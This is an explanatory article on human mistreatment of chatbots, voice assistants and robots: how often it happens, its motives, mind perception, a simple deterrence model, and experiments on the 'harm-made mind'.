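# What deters people from mistreating AI agents: sanctions, reputation and the moral cost of doing harm

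## What counts as mistreating an AI agent, and what could hold people back

Mistreating an AI agent means treating a chatbot, voice assistant, robot or software player in a game in a way that would count as cruelty, abuse or exploitation if the agent could be wronged. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study why people do this and what stops them.

The deterrents to mistreating an AI agent vary with the circumstances. When a man alone at home types insults at a chatbot that botched his recipe, nobody will read them except perhaps the company that runs the chatbot. When a passer-by kicks over a delivery robot on a busy pavement, the robot's owner can send a bill and onlookers can judge the passer-by. A woman playing a game for money against a computer program notices that the program cooperates every round, promises to do the same, and then keeps all the money. She breaks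 no law or rule of the game and ends up richer, so only her conscience could hold her back.

Philosophers call a being that can be wronged a moral patient, and it is an open question whether any machine is one. Few scientists believe that current chatbots can feel pain, according to Nautilus' *Be Nice to Your Chatbot* (2026), though they do not rule it out. The definition does not depend on the answer, because calling the insults over the recipe mistreatment means that they would be mistreatment if they were aimed at a person.

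Such a word is also useful in practice, because guilt, disapproval and fines fall on the person even if the machine feels nothing. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people one of three half-minute videos. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time; in the others, people laughed at, kicked and pushed a two-legged robot or a Unitree G1 humanoid. Viewers of the spider video tended to answer that the robot was just a machine and that property law covered the matter. Many viewers of the other two videos discussed the character of the person doing the kicking, and one asked whether somebody who bullies a machine would bully a child. Judging a person's character this way requires no view on robot consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Nautilus that cruelty to a chatbot brutalises the person who practises it, an argument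 that goes back to Kant and also requires no such view. De Angeli, in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, asked whether bullying and sexual harassment of talking programs call for new moral norms or whether the ordinary ones are enough.

### How common it is

An often-repeated figure is that 10 to 50 percent of interactions with conversational agents (programs that people talk or type to) are abusive. Nautilus repeated it in October 2026, and Siegel did so in an essay on chatbot design, but neither gave a method. The figure seems to come from an undated interview with Sheryl Brahnam, a computer scientist at Missouri State University, which Faggella wrote up in *Calling Siri Names?*. The write-up names no study or sample, and it defines abuse very broadly. An exchange counts as abusive if it contains words that would be unacceptable between people, or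 if the user merely fails to treat the agent according to its intended role, as when a pupil does not treat a teaching program as a teacher.

Estimates of abuse depend heavily on whether off-topic chat is counted. In *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom*, Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering (2008) read every exchange that pupils aged 14 and 15 had over two days with Joan, a keyword-matching program with a woman's face, meant to help with a geography assignment. Of 745 exchanges, 38 concerned the assignment. The researchers judged 116 unacceptable for a school because they were sexual or flirtatious, contained swearing, or mentioned drugs or violence. The abuse rate is therefore about 16 percent if only offensive content is counted, and up to 95 percent if all off-task talk is included. The 10-to-50 percent range is not a useful estimate of how often people are cruel to machines.

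Counts with a stated method are mostly lower. *Let's Change the Subject* (2019) used a keyword search on about 600,000 conversations with users in the United States and classed about 5 percent as abusive. In *Does how you talk to your AI assistant matter?*, Jeraj (2021) gives the same share for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. He also gives a reported 30 percent for Kuki, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman, but describes no method for that figure. Times Higher Education reported an older finding by De Angeli that 11 percent of conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot of the 2000s, were pornographic and 10 percent of the words were offensive. The last figure is a share of words, so it should not be compared directly with shares of conversations.

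Keyword searches pick up people who swear out of frustration and miss abuse in polite words. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) instead had eight gender-studies students read and label 6,837 user utterances to three systems, and 20.4 percent of the labels fell in the abusive range. That figure needs care because, for two of the systems (Alana v2, a social bot on Alexa, and an online version of the 1960s psychotherapist program ELIZA), the researchers deliberately drew extra conversations with offensive words to get enough examples of abuse. For CarbonBot, an assistant on Facebook Messenger that tried to sell carbon offsets, they included everything people wrote, and 6.7 percent of the labels were abusive. Across all three systems, 92 percent of the abuse targeted the system itself. The students sometimes disagreed about what counted as abuse, for example when a user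 wrote only "wtf".

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) provide the largest count, and the only one here that covers large language models in general use, in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*. They examined 777,453 English conversations that people held in 2023 with 25 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, on a demonstration site and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. At least one of their two detectors, a list of hostile phrases and OpenAI's moderation classifier, flagged 4.96 percent of user messages.

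A language model acting as judge found genuine hostility toward the assistant in only 11.5 percent of the messages flagged for profanity and 8.1 percent of those flagged for harassment by the moderation classifier alone. Most of the rest of the harassment group were requests for toxic material such as racist jokes. A narrower set of flags covered 3 percent of messages, or 0.90 percent after correction for such errors. Even among the genuine hits from the phrase list, about half are coercion or sexual solicitation. Many of these are jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions), which a user can paste in without ill will.

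One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 that should have been. That sample is far too small to establish a rate, and the missed cases need not all be attacks on the assistant, but the low end of the margin of error, 5.5 percent, is higher than the total share the detectors flagged. Visitors come to Chatbot Arena to probe models, so Zeng and colleagues warn against treating any of these rates as typical of ordinary use. Harassment varied thirteenfold between models, from 0.54 percent of conversations with Claude 1 to 7.21 percent with a model called fastchat-t5-3b. Most of that variation was present in users' opening messages, before the model had answered, which suggests that different models attract different people.

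*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation classifier to study companion chatbots and found that users started harmful exchanges far more often than the bots did. There is no comparable count for robots. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* lists delivery robots that people kicked over, driverless cars with slashed tyres and hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot found dismembered in Philadelphia in 2015, but the list can't show how common such attacks are because it leaves out the robots that people walked past. None of these figures covers cheating a cooperative program for money. For chatbots and voice assistants, it seems a fair guess that a few messages in a hundred are abusive, with a good deal more for some personas and audiences.

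### The minds people see in machines

People may hesitate to insult a program because it seems to have a mind. Psychologists call it mind perception when people attribute mental capacities to another being, whether or not it has them. Heather Gray and her colleagues at Harvard measured this in 2007 with an online survey of more than 2,000 people. Respondents compared pairs drawn from thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. For each pair, they judged which character had more of one of 18 capacities, such as the ability to feel pain.

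The answers fell along two dimensions, agency and experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) defines agency as the capacity to plan and act, and experience as the capacity to sense and feel. *Two dimensions of mind perception*, a Science News account, lists self-control, memory and planning under agency, and hunger, fear, pain and joy under experience. (Some psychologists argue for three components instead: body, heart and mind.) The distinction matters because something can seem to have one capacity without the other. A chess program may strike its opponent as a formidable planner that feels nothing, and it is hard to see how anyone could hurt such a thing.

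Seeing a victim as capable of experience does not guarantee restraint. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed 417 people an eleven-second video in which a man attacks either another person or a NAO, a small humanoid robot. Viewers rated the agency and experience of the two victims differently, and the attack on the robot distressed them less. But viewers who scored high on hostile sexism, or on support for social hierarchy, credited the victim with more capacity for experience and still found the attack funnier than other viewers did. These are correlations in a young and mostly Hispanic sample, and the participants only watched an attack. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that making a robot seem more sentient will make it safer.

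People might also hold back from mistreating an AI agent even if they don't believe it has a mind. According to the theory that computers are social actors, people automatically apply social rules to a machine once it has enough social cues, such as a voice or a body. Veletsianos and colleagues describe classic demonstrations in which people rated a computer more favourably when it had praised their performance, and applied gender stereotypes to computers based on voice alone.

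Those machines were far simpler than a modern chatbot, and the effect may have worn off since. Heyselaar (2023) concluded that it has, in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but still found one in older adults, especially those aged 43 to 51. A language model that can converse offers many more social cues than a desktop computer, so a null result for desktops cannot settle how people treat language models.

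The effect doesn't necessarily make people polite, because harassment follows a social script too. Cercas Curry and colleagues found that Alana v2, which had a female name and voice, received significantly more sexual harassment than CarbonBot, which had no gender markers. They had sampled the two differently, so the size of the gap means little.

### A simple model of the decision

Guilt and social habit work from inside the person, while fines and other people's disapproval work from outside. To weigh them against each other one can borrow from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a choice in which the offender compares the gain with the punishment, discounted by the chance of incurring it. With reputation and conscience added, a person mistreats the agent if

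B > pS + qR + M

B is what the person gains from the mistreatment, such as money, amusement or relief. S is the external sanction, a penalty that someone else imposes, and p is its probability. R is the reputational cost, what the person loses when others think worse of them, and q is its probability. M is the moral cost, which is the guilt, distress or damage to self-image that the person feels for doing harm. M is not multiplied by a probability because the person always witnesses their own act.

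Suppose, purely for illustration, that B = 5, S = 100, p = 0.001, R = 20 and q = 0.05. The sanction then contributes 0.1 and reputation contributes 1, so M must exceed 3.9 to deter mistreatment. The sanction is five times as large as the loss of reputation but contributes a tenth as much, because it is so unlikely. In a private chat q = 0, which leaves only the sanction's 0.1, so M must exceed 4.9. If the user also feels no guilt, the chance of a sanction would have to rise from one in a thousand to more than one in twenty to deter mistreatment.

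For the man with the recipe, p is small but no longer zero. Nautilus reports that Anthropic now forbids repeated and purposeless cruelty toward its Claude models. The assistant can also impose a penalty itself. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subjected eight AI configurations to sustained scripted abuse, and the assistant declared the conversation over in 62 of 384 cases. This penalty is much more likely than a fine, but much lighter. For the woman in the money game, both outside terms are zero, so the inequality compares only the money with M.

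Joan's pupils faced almost no outside consequences for what they said to her. Their teachers had no access to the transcripts, and Joan could only answer back. On one day, 11 of the 25 pupils who used her made sexually explicit remarks, and on the next day 10 of 26 did. The same remarks to a classmate could bring detention or expulsion. Veletsianos and colleagues thought it very likely that pupils would behave better if they knew a teacher would read along, but they did not test this. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the abuse came from the lack of penalties and how much from a low M toward a machine.

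People often mistreat agents without making the calculation that the model assumes. In the data of Zeng and colleagues, jailbreaks and other coercive messages were most frequent in the user's opening message, at 1.14 percent, and fell by half in the next. Profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.84 percent of opening messages to 1.25 percent of twelfth messages. A prepared jailbreak looks planned and fits the inequality well enough, but an insult twelve messages in looks more like temper. Hostility also tended to persist. After a message that the phrase list had flagged, the odds that it would flag the next one were about 27 times as high, other things equal. That could reflect habit, a bad mood or the kind of person who is typing, and the inequality has no term for any of these.

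The terms also affect one another, although the plus signs imply that they are independent. A company rule might persuade users that cruelty to a chatbot is wrong and so raise M, or it might make them focus on not getting caught and so lower M. An audience can shame a person, but if the audience laughs, it adds to B. Perceived experience can also work both ways. If a robot seems to suffer, most people may feel worse about hurting it, but a few may enjoy it more. Some people never see a harm to weigh. One viewer of the spider robot in the experiment by Yang and colleagues wondered how many legs it could lose and still move.

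## What people gain from mistreating machines

In the model, B is whatever a person gains from mistreating an AI agent. Outside the laboratory, this is seldom money. It may be relief from anger, amusement, a feeling of being in charge, or an answer that a chatbot would otherwise refuse to give. A single kick or insult can bring several of these at once, which makes motives hard to separate. Researchers can ask people why they did it, but people may not know, or may prefer an answer that flatters them. Researchers can also change one condition in an experiment and see whether the abuse increases.

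### Frustration and plain advantage

Most people would probably name frustration first as a reason for mistreating machines. In *Rage Against the Machine*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes getting angry at a supermarket checkout that never registers the weight of the shopping and then locks until an attendant checks for unpaid goods. The wasted time and the implied accusation of theft both annoy Williams.

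Chatbot logs provide similar evidence. Zeng and colleagues examined about 721,000 user replies to assistants from the 2023 conversations in their data, and found higher odds of hostility when the assistant had just apologised. The pattern appeared in 20 of 23 models. The apology may not cause the hostility, since assistants tend to apologise after a mistake or a complaint, when the user may already be annoyed. Models that apologised more often received less hostility overall, so a company could not count on making users politer by training its chatbot not to apologise.

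A cash reward may be a stronger motive for attacking a robot than the robot's malfunctioning. Lindsay Ouellette, a social psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, ran four experiments about a food delivery robot for her doctoral dissertation. She distinguished instrumental violence, which is a means to money, status or attention, from moral violence, where the attacker thinks the robot deserves it for dawdling, blocking the path or malfunctioning. She told Billy Penn (2026), a local news site, that she had expected malfunction to be the stronger motive but found the opposite. She told Temple Now (2026), the university's news site, that people may say kicking the robot is wrong and not who they are, and then do it for $100.

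The $100 raises B, while a malfunction mostly lowers M, because a kick that seems deserved brings less guilt. The reluctant kickers evidently had some M, but less than $100 worth. This doesn't show that people attack robots in the street mostly for money, since nobody pays passers-by $100 to kick a delivery robot. A robot that made someone miss a train might provoke that person more than one that merely breaks down. Ouellette also describes her outcome as willingness to aggress, which isn't quite the same as kicking.

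Sometimes people mistreat a robot just to get past it. Philip Dames, a robotics engineer at Temple University, told Temple Now that robots usually travel down the middle of a corridor because their sensors then cover both sides equally well, but this irritates people who have to walk around them. Shoving the robot aside clears the way whether or not the person is angry. There seems to be no experiment on this motive.

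People who mistreat models online often want an answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Zeng and colleagues used a list of phrases to flag 6,403 messages as jailbreaks. These messages contained only 2,199 distinct texts, and a single template accounted for 191 of them. Many users were evidently pasting in prompts that they hoped had already worked for someone else.

People don't necessarily enjoy punishing a failing machine, even when they have permission. In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) told 20 participants to teach a six-legged, insect-like robot to stay on a marked path by scolding it, then dazzling it with a flashlight, and finally snapping off its legs. The robot moved at random and learned nothing, so it failed often. Participants preferred the more abstract punishments and felt uncomfortable with the humanlike ones. But they were following instructions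 in a laboratory, and the robot's failures did them no harm, so the study is a poor test of how people behave when they are really angry.

### Curiosity and amusement

Children in a Japanese shopping mall insulted a social robot, kept blocking its path and sometimes kicked and punched it. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues asked children who had committed the more serious abuse why they did it. Over 13 days they obtained usable interviews with 23 children aged five to nine. Most said they had been curious about the robot's reactions or had enjoyed abusing it, and most considered it humanlike. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing to it.

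That last figure does not measure how many of the children thought they were causing pain, because a child can believe that a robot perceives a kick without believing that it suffers. The researchers also interviewed only children who had been rough with the robot. Well-behaved children may have found it just as humanlike, in which case seeing it that way would not explain the abuse. And a seven-year-old may say "I wanted to see what it would do" because it sounds acceptable to an adult who has just watched the punching.

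Curiosity is a plausible starting point. Yamada, Kanda and Tomita observed children from their first encounter with a robot, through kicking and punching, to the moment they left, and built a model of the process. Someone who blocks a robot to see whether it will go around them can learn that it protests, and then has a reason to try something worse. In 2015, engineers described a shopping-mall robot they had programmed to avoid children, which prevents this escalation. Adults may react differently to a robot's protests. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, adults hesitate to mistreat a robot whose responses seem alive, and empathic adults hesitate more. A robot's cry might therefore deter adults even if it encourages children.

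Plenty of adults abuse chatbots for fun. Steve Worswick, who developed the chatbot Mitsuku (later renamed Kuki), first built a "six-year-old" teddy bear that chatted with visitors to his music website. More people came for the bear than for the music, and much of their attention was sexual. People also abuse his Santa Claus chatbot. Experience Magazine's *When users get mean, these chatbots sass back* (2020) reports that every Christmas season they call Santa fat and invite him to a threesome with Mrs. Claus. Presumably few of these users are angry or frustrated with Santa. They seem to find it funny to say something filthy to a figure from childhood.

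Friends or followers can make mistreating a machine as a joke more rewarding. Uber Eats delivery robots arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026, and within three weeks videos showed people sitting on them, covering them in graffiti and kicking one over. The news site Billy Penn names likes and attention on social media as a big motive, and mentions that the company Social Robotics sued the streamer IShowSpeed over damage to its "Rizzbot" during a livestream. Filming is common among the attacks that become known because the videos are how they become known. These cases don't show how much an audience adds, which would require comparing how the same people behave with and without their friends.

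Some people mistreat chatbots even without an audience or a visible reaction. For *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots built on generative AI talk to people who had posted toxic comments online. They analysed 150 of the 553 conversations closely, and trolling was one of six themes they identified. Some users tried to manipulate or demean the bots, which never answered with anger or frustration. Companion chatbots can be more rewarding because they often play along. *Illusions of Intimacy* analysed companion dialogues and found that the bots did so in roughly 60 to 70 percent of their responses to extreme sexual or violent language from users, and in about 45 percent of their responses to harassment. Outright resistance was less typical, except where self-harm was concerned. Some of this must be role-play that would be harmless between consenting adults, so the figures are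 better evidence of how easily users get the scene they want than of how many want to be cruel.

### Power and resentment

Worswick also told Experience Magazine that the bullying increased when Mitsuku responded stoically to abuse. Curiosity explains this badly, because a user who wanted only a reaction should have got bored. A user who wanted to win, however, might have taken the lack of resistance for a victory. This is one developer's impression, but it suggests that some people want to feel dominant.

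Feeling powerful did not make people see less mind in a robot in Keijsers and Bartneck's *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), although research on how people treat each other suggests that it makes them see less mind in other people. The study gave some participants a sense of power before an exchange with a virtual robot, and then measured how abusively participants talked to it. Those who had been given a sense of power even abused the less humanlike version of the robot significantly less than the others did.

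Keijsers and colleagues ran another study with a Nao robot, which 143 people met online as an animation and 74 met in person. The robot guessed the emotions on photographed faces. After each guess, the participant set its energy supply from 0 to 100, and a low setting dimmed its lights and slurred its speech. Some participants were "teachers" who decided which answers were correct, while others were "assistants" who had to accept the answer they were given. The teachers felt more powerful, but power affected how participants treated the robot only in combination with other conditions.

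None of this rules out a wish to dominate as a motive. People who feel less powerful may shout at Alexa to prove themselves, while those who already feel powerful may have no need to. A wish to dominate would also fit the experiment by Garcia Goo and colleagues, in which viewers who favoured social hierarchy found the attack funnier.

The Nao experiment also touched on resentment. Half the participants saw an extra 20 seconds of video about robots replacing workers and about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Among assistants who had not seen it, those who credited the robot with more mind were kinder, and the model predicts about 40 points more energy at the top of the mind scale than at the bottom. Among assistants who had seen it, the relation reversed, and the model predicts about 28 points less energy at the top than at the bottom. This may be because a clever robot is a more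 alarming rival than a stupid one, but the video did not make people report feeling more threatened, so the researchers could not say what it had changed. Participants also rated the robot's mind only after punishing it, and may have adjusted the rating to fit what they had done.

Daryl Cameron, a psychologist at Penn State, connects the attacks in Philadelphia with fears that AI will take people's jobs, according to Penn State SSRI's *Daryl Cameron video on human empathy and robots*. Ouellette tested a version of this idea and found that stories about displaced workers did not change how willing her participants were to attack the robot. That counts against job fears as a general motive, though a courier who has lost shifts to robots might well react differently from someone who reads about job losses in an experiment.

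There has been no such test for resentment of surveillance, but there are some striking cases. San Francisco residents reportedly knocked over a Knightscope patrol robot and smeared it with faeces after an animal shelter had used it to monitor homeless people (Popular Science). In Philadelphia, a passer-by described delivery robots to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as "police surveillance bots". There is no proof that the robots there work with the police, although other companies have given police footage from similar machines. Smashing a robot for this reason is like smashing a security camera, because the attacker is angry at the owner and it hardly matters whether the robot has a mind.

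### Mere objects or social targets

Two common explanations for why people abuse machines seem to contradict each other. One is that people see machines as mere objects that can't be hurt. If so, abuse should fall as machines come to seem more like people. The other is that machines seem enough like people to be worth insulting, in which case abuse should rise as the resemblance grows.

Keijsers and Bartneck provide the best support for the first. The less mind participants attributed to the virtual robot, the more aggressively they answered it, in every condition except the one with the less humanlike robot and no prime. Ordinary vandalism also fits. Donald Hantula, who supervised Ouellette's dissertation, told Billy Penn that there is a baseline amount of vandalism whatever the target. If so, a delivery robot is just another target, like a bus stop.

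Some evidence for the second explanation comes from Cleverbot, a chatbot that predates today's language models. In 2021 Keijsers, Bartneck and Friederike Eyssel analysed 283 conversations with it and found more verbal aggression and more sexual comments where it behaved in a more humanlike way. They changed nothing about the chatbot, so the abuse could have caused the humanlike behaviour. Cleverbot learns its replies from what people type, and an insult may well bring out an unusually human retort. Nomura's study also offers some support for the second explanation, with the reservations above, because most of the children thought that they were hitting something humanlike.

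Some researchers add that people bully robots, kicking and insulting them as they would a living creature, rather than vandalise them by setting them on fire or scratching their paint. This is true of many robots on legs or small wheels, but less true of driverless cars. Popular Science notes that people set fire to one Waymo and destroyed it. Perhaps the kind of abuse depends on whether the machine looks like a creature or a car.

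Ouellette found that participants were about as willing to harm a robot with human design features as one without them, so humanlike looks neither protected the robot nor made it a more tempting target. In an earlier conference paper, *From Fiction to Friction* (2025), she reported more aggression toward robots after a framing that dehumanised them. The two results could both hold if dehumanising descriptions increase aggression but humanlike looks don't reduce it. Alternatively, the earlier effect may have weakened in later experiments.

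The contradiction shrinks if we separate how human a machine seems from whether it seems to have a mind. Keijsers and Bartneck found that a robot's humanlikeness did not by itself predict aggression, but the mind people saw in it did. A humanlike manner can add to B by making abuse more entertaining, since the machine has a face that reacts or a voice that answers back. Doubt that the machine can be hurt lowers M. Someone can therefore pick a machine for its resemblance to a person and still feel free to torment it because it isn't one. Williams makes a similar argument about anger, proposing a stance between those we take toward objects and people, in which we judge a machine without holding it fully responsible.

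If that is right, people are most likely to mistreat a machine that talks like a person and that they firmly believe has no mind. Many people would describe current chatbots that way. But none of the experiments behind this argument used a large language model, so applying it to chatbots is still a guess.

### Whether venting brings relief

Venting anger can leave people angrier than sitting quietly, as the psychologist Brad Bushman found in a 2002 experiment. His result counts against the old idea of catharsis, that expressing anger uses it up, which people might use to defend swearing at a chatbot as good for them and better than swearing at a person. Bushman tested 600 students who had just received insulting comments on an essay. Some hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, some hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly. Those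 who thought about their critic felt angriest afterwards and were the most aggressive when they got the chance to blast that critic with noise. Those who sat quietly were the least aggressive.

In 2024 Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman pooled 154 studies with just over 10,000 participants. Calming activities such as meditation and breathing exercises reduced anger, while activities that raise arousal made no difference on average.

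Shouting at a chatbot that has botched a recipe looks much like the worst of Bushman's conditions, since the user is thinking about the offender the whole time. It may be worse than hitting a punching bag, because the chatbot can reply with another wrong answer. Hostility persisted in the logs of Zeng and colleagues, as one would expect if venting failed to calm people, though a lasting bad mood would produce the same pattern. A direct test would annoy people with a chatbot, let only some of them insult it, and measure their anger afterwards. But people act on the relief they expect, so someone who believes in venting may keep swearing at machines even if it never makes them feel better.

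## How perceiving a mind makes harm feel wrong

People mistreat a machine only if what they gain outweighs M, the guilt or distress of doing harm. Psychologists commonly explain this guilt as the result of several steps. Suppose someone twists the arm of a small robot and it whimpers. The whimper, like a frightened face or a shaky voice, is a cue that leads the person to credit the robot with experience, the capacity to feel. The person then believes that twisting its arm hurts it and that hurting it for fun is wrong, so they feel guilty and perhaps let go.

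The sequence can fail at any point. The person may take the whimper for a recording, think that a robot's pain doesn't matter, or know that the harm is wrong and enjoy causing it anyway. Distress can also arise without a judgement that something is wrong. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one viewer of the spider robot called its treatment morally acceptable but said that it still hurt to see and that they couldn't explain why.

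There is good evidence that cues can lead people to see a robot as able to feel. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, described a robot named George to 75 people. Those who read that George could detect and show emotions rated its capacity for feelings at 3.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.48 among those who read that it had no emotional abilities. The two groups gave similar ratings for how well George could think and act.

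Pictures can have the same effect. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people a computer-drawn human or robotic face, sometimes with a burn on one side. People rated the burned faces, both human and robotic, as more capable of feeling pain than the unburned ones. But the burned robotic face still averaged under 3 out of 7, so people on the whole doubted that it could feel pain.

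### An agent who intends and a patient who suffers

According to the theory of dyadic morality, people recognise a wrong by matching it to a template with two roles, an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. In a theft, for example, the thief is the agent and the victim is the patient. The agent needs agency, which is why people blame children less than adults, and the patient needs experience, above all the capacity for pain.

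Other psychologists dispute that all of morality fits this template, since people also condemn disobedience, disrespect and private acts that seem to hurt nobody. Defenders of the theory reply that people tend to see a victim even in these cases. In research that Wieringa and colleagues cite, people saw more victims in apparently harmless wrongs when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think.

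If someone sees a man stab a robot out of spite, the act has a wrongdoer but no apparent victim, because robots aren't supposed to suffer. The theory predicts that the observer will fill the victim's role by crediting the robot with a capacity for pain. The observer senses that something wrong is happening before perceiving a mind in the robot, which reverses the usual order.

The roles of agent and victim also seem to exclude each other. In seven studies reported in *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) found that people who had done good or evil seemed less vulnerable to having it done to them, and that recipients of good or evil seemed less capable of doing right or wrong. If this carries over to software, people may see a chatbot that gives advice and makes serious mistakes as an agent, and find it hard to see it as a victim. That would be one reason for people to sympathize less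 with a capable machine than with a helpless one.

### The harm-made mind

*The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) tested whether intentional harm leads people to attribute more mind to victims that seem to have little or none. In four experiments, people read about intentional harm to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state. In one story a nurse unplugged the patient's food supply, and in another a scientist stabbed a robot named George in the sensors with a scalpel. Readers of these stories attributed more mind to the victim than people who read that nothing bad had happened. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* adds that they credited the victims with hunger, self-control and planning as well as pain. This inference is odd, because damage to a robot's sensors is no evidence that it can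 plan.

A fifth experiment had the opposite result. People who read that a boss had physically abused Sharon, an ordinary conscious woman, thought she had less of a mind and less ability to feel pain. Ward and his colleagues concluded that harm leads people to attribute more mind to victims without minds, but less to victims who clearly have them.

Küster and Swiderska point out that the limits of the rating scale might explain part of this contrast. A robot's rating starts near the bottom, so it has little room to fall, while Sharon's starts near the top. In their own experiment, the burn raised perceived mind overall and did not lower it in the human face. They found no significant difference in this effect between human and robot. The agent's intention mattered less than the theory suggests, because people saw about as much mind in a face with a taser pointed at it as in one being offered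 a flower.

Wieringa and colleagues repeated the George study in two experiments, with 429 and 677 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for both. Some participants read that Dr Richardson, George's caretaker, often stabbed its sensors because he envied the robot's creator. Others read that he often re-oiled its circuits. In the second experiment, Dr Richardson was the creator, was bored by the upkeep and knew he was harming the robot. These changes were meant to make readers see George as the intended victim. Half the participants in each experiment read that George could detect and show emotions, and half read that it had no emotional abilities.

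Participants then said how far they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Experiment and description of George | Stabbed | Re-oiled |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First experiment, no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second experiment, shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second experiment, no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

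The harm-made mind effect is therefore real but small. Stabbing raised the average in every row by between 0.2 and 0.6 of a point, but every average stayed well below the midpoint of 4. People still disagreed that George could feel pain, though slightly less firmly after the stabbing. The effect was much smaller than in the 2013 study, and the description of George's emotions made a bigger difference than the stabbing. The evidence did not support Wieringa and colleagues' prediction that stabbing would raise the ratings more for the emotional George.

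Readers judged the stabbing clearly wrong, rating it 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second on a scale where 1 means extremely wrong. They also judged Dr Richardson a less kind and helpful person. But they did not judge the stabbing significantly more wrong when George could show emotions, even though they were then more willing to believe that George could feel pain. This result fits poorly with the simple idea that harm seems wrong because people think the victim can feel. Readers may have been condemning envy or the destruction of an expensive machine, and neither depends on what George feels.

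Küster and Swiderska found that people judged it more wrong to point a taser at a human face than at a robotic one (2.29 versus 3.63 on a seven-point scale where 1 means definitely wrong). People see more feeling in human faces, so this fits the theory that perceiving a mind makes harm feel wrong. But people may also care more about humans, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

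### Why harm can seem to leave perceived mind unchanged

The 2013 study found that harm raised the overall mind that people saw in George. Wieringa and colleagues found no such overall rise. The stabbing changed ratings of George's mind by −0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. They then split this total into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

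Here a is how much the stabbing raised the pain rating, and b is how much the mind rating rose with each extra point of perceived pain. Their product is the indirect effect, the part of the stabbing's effect on the mind rating that occurs through perceived pain. The direct effect is the difference in mind ratings that remains between people who gave the same pain rating but read different stories.

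In the first experiment, the stabbing raised perceived pain by roughly 0.3 points, and each extra point of pain went with roughly 0.4 more points of perceived mind, an indirect effect of 0.13. But among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing rated George's mind 0.18 points lower than those who had read about the oiling. This direct effect of −0.18 brings the total to −0.05. In the second experiment, the indirect effect of 0.20 and the direct effect of −0.21 almost cancelled. Statisticians call this suppression, and anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the stabbing made no difference.

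Harm had a significant negative direct effect on perceived experience but not on perceived agency. The estimates are close, though (−0.19 and −0.22 for experience, −0.15 and −0.19 for agency), so it is not clear that harm lowers perceived experience more than perceived agency.

Wieringa and colleagues suggest that readers may have denied George a mind to justify what happened to it, much as many people deny minds to the animals they eat. Or readers may have recoiled at first and then reasoned themselves out of that reaction, since they had plenty of time to remind themselves that George was a machine. Denying George a mind may also have been a way to cope with unease, because some people find robots that react to emotions eerie. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not vary how long people had to think or measure how uneasy they felt. If second thoughts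 are the cause, the negative effect should shrink when people have to answer fast.

A statistical artefact could also produce these results. Some people attribute minds to machines more readily than others do, which raises their ratings of both pain and mind. If the stabbing slightly raised pain ratings and did nothing else, someone who rated George's pain at 3 after reading about the stabbing may be less inclined to see minds in machines than someone who gave the same rating after reading about the oiling, because the scalpel accounts for part of the first person's rating. Among people with equal pain ratings, those who read about the stabbing would then attribute less mind to George, even though the stabbing had not lowered anyone's rating of its mind. The calculation would show a positive indirect effect and a negative direct effect that cancel, as in both experiments. People may still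 have dehumanised George, but the negative coefficients are weak evidence that they did.

In *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) found a similar pattern when they asked how much people liked a robot. In the first of two experiments, 559 people watched a humanoid robot either stacking boxes on a shelf or trying to pick up a box while a man knocked it away with a hockey stick and then pushed the robot over. Those who saw the mistreatment felt much more empathy, and people who felt more empathy tended to like the robot more. At equal levels of empathy, however, people liked the mistreated robot less. Overall, they liked it slightly more than the undisturbed robot in this experiment and slightly less in the second, which had 396 participants. The same statistical caution applies, and a robot lying on its back may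 also simply look less impressive than one that completes its work.

### Denying that the victim can feel

Dehumanisation, the denial of mind or human traits to a target, has two main forms. People can see others as animals, who lack reason and self-control, or as machines, which lack feelings. They can easily see robots in the second way. Küster and Swiderska describe research in which Italians saw Haitian victims of natural disasters as animal-like and Japanese victims as machine-like. Both views went with less empathy, and so with less willingness to help.

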